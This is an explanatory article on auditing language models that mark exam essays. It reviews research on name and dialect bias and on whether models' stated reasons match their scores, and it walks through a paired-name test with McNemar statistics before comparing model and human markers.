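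Dialect can matter too, though the evidence doesn't come from marking. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score text during a language model's training. These models often scored African American Language lower than equivalent text in mainstream English. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that the preference reversed between topics, so an exam board would have to test each subject separately.

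### Whether the reasons predict the mark

If a model's stated reasons describe what produced its score, removing the passages it names should change the score. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, tested this on transcripts of mathematics lessons, which models scored from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Nine language models each named ten sentences as the most influential on the score. Deleting all ten changed the score by 0.03 to 0.39 points on average, depending on the model. For three of the models, the researchers also tried deleting random sentences. Deleting the named sentences changed the score more than deleting random ones, but the effect was still small.

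The lists shared only one or two sentences with those SHAP produced for other scoring models. Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful, but the evidence is mixed, because deleting the sentences SHAP chose changed those models' scores by a similar amount, 0.05 to 0.33 points. None of the language models scored the lessons more accurately than giving every lesson the same middling score would have. The study provides stronger evidence that a few quoted sentences rarely account for a score than that one method explains the score well.

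A comment may also divide a mark into criteria that the model did not judge separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh's *Inside the Scorer* (2026) looked for directions inside 25 models that corresponded to criteria such as grammar and vocabulary, much as Karvonen and Marks had for race and gender. The researchers then pushed the models' activations along each direction. If grammar had its own influence on the score, pushing along the grammar direction should have raised the score of an essay with bad grammar much more than pushing along the vocabulary direction. On average, the matching direction had an advantage of only 0.007 points, about 2% of that direction's effect.

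This finding weakens the case for having a model score each criterion separately and combining the scores with published weights, because the separate scores might all reflect the same overall impression. But the models Huang and colleagues studied were small, had not been trained to follow instructions and agreed only modestly with human markers, so the finding may not apply to the models exam boards would use.

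### A test an exam board could run

Imagine that an exam board plans to use a language model to mark essays out of 40, with a pass mark of 24. It takes 400 essays from earlier years and has the model mark each one under a name common in group A and again under a name common in group B. Earlier studies suggest several precautions:

- **Use the real prompt and mark scheme.** The hiring models seemed fair until the prompt became realistic. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) also found that asking for ratings or rankings could matter as much as the names.
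- **Include good and bad essays.** A model that gives everyone full marks will pass the test without being fair.
- **Use many names for each group.** *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) lists its own use of three names per gender and origin as a weakness. The board should also check that the model associates the names with the intended groups, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) did. Names can still signal social class as well as ethnicity, according to *AgentFairBench* (2026).
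- **Add a version without a name.** In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), Qwen 3.7 Max gave scores 2.7 to 5.8 points lower whenever it saw a surname, whichever kind it was.
- **Mark some identical copies twice.** This shows how much marks vary by chance.

Suppose essays score an average of 0.6 marks less under group B names, and the differences between the paired marks have a standard deviation of 3. The standard error is 3/√400, or 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9 marks. With 100 essays it would run from 0 to 1.2, and the board could not be sure there was any bias. The results at the pass mark are:

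| | Passes under group B name | Fails under group B name |
|---|---|---|
| Passes under group A name | 262 | 26 |
| Fails under group A name | 10 | 102 |

The pass rate is 72% under group A names and 68% under group B names. The 364 essays with the same result both times say nothing about bias, so the board looks at the other 36. If names made no difference, these should split about evenly. McNemar's test, which Karvonen and Marks also used, measures how far they depart from that:

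(26 − 10)² / (26 + 10) = 7.1

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the board has good evidence of bias. It could then remove the names from the two comments on each of the 26 essays and ask examiners whether both comments describe the same work. If the model called the same paragraph concise under one name and thin under the other, its comments would be hiding the bias.

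Boards that already hide names need a version of the test that changes the writing. Some examiners could reword essays in a dialect or with non-native phrasing, and others could confirm that the content was the same. If the mark scheme rewards good English, some loss of marks is justified. But if the rewording lowered the model's mark by 2.0 and trained examiners' marks by 1.2, the board would have to explain the extra 0.8.

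A careful test may not detect bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple testing. This result is a reason not to assume that every current model has the bias that Karvonen and Marks found. It applies only to the models, prompts and names tested, and suppliers often update their models, so a board would need to repeat its test after each update.

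Treating names fairly would not make the marks accurate either. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which AI tools gave higher marks than human markers on average. A paired test would miss this because both versions of an essay would gain equally. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) warns that a model can also mark far too harshly in ways that testing a single prompt does not reveal. The board therefore also needs to compare the model's marks with those of experienced examiners.

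### Human markers cannot fully explain themselves either

A defender of AI marking could object that this holds models to a standard that people do not meet. Nobody can inspect human markers' reasoning, and markers often form an overall impression first and find reasons afterwards. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, looked for evidence of this pattern in 400 gradings of 100 school essays by ten tutors. For each grading, the tutor scored ten criteria, giving a total mark out of 40, and highlighted passages to support each score.

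The researchers built a formula that reconstructed each mark from the criteria and the highlighted passages. Removing one of the most important criteria, such as description, lowered the reconstructed mark by about 25% on average, while removing passages made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that tutors may choose passages to justify a mark they have already decided.

This may be true, but the formula could hardly have given another result. It gives a criterion the tutor's score if the tutor highlighted at least one passage, so deleting one of several passages cannot change the result. Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the structure of explanations, not what caused the marks. A more useful finding is that 6.8% of the variation in marks depended on which tutor marked the work, even though all the tutors used the same criteria.

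There is stronger evidence that human markers are influenced by things they would never mention in a comment, such as the order in which they mark. Pei, Wang and Li (2023) analysed more than 30 million grading records from a large American university and found that work marked later received lower marks and harsher comments. The university's software listed students by surname, so students late in the alphabet were at a disadvantage.

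A marker's comment is not good evidence that the mark was unbiased, whether the marker is a person or a model, so both need testing. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a trial that gives teachers identical work under random names. The exam board would run the same test on its model.

However, a biased model can affect far more students than one biased human marker. Suppose 100,000 students take the exam, 20,000 of them with group B names. If one model marks every essay and lowers group B's pass rate by 4 percentage points, 800 fewer of them pass. If 500 people mark 200 essays each and one of them has the same bias, that person marks about 40 essays by group B students, and one or two fewer pass. Human markers can share a bias, as the surname records show, but their individual habits differ and partly cancel out, which can't happen when one model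 marks every essay.

Scale also makes a model easier to test and correct. It can mark the same essay under a hundred names without the earlier versions affecting the mark, which no person could do. If the board finds a bias, it can correct every mark at once, whereas retraining 500 markers is slow and may not work. The board benefits only if it runs the tests and can change or replace the model.

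Human markers and models also differ in who is responsible for a mark. A board can ask a human marker to reread an essay and defend the mark, and can stop using someone who marks unfairly. If it asks a model to defend a mark, it gets another comment that may also leave out the bias. The model bears no consequences if that comment is wrong, so the people who chose it have to answer for its marks. A student cannot run a paired test herself, so she depends on the board to run one, publish the results and have an examiner re-mark essays that the model may have marked unfairly.
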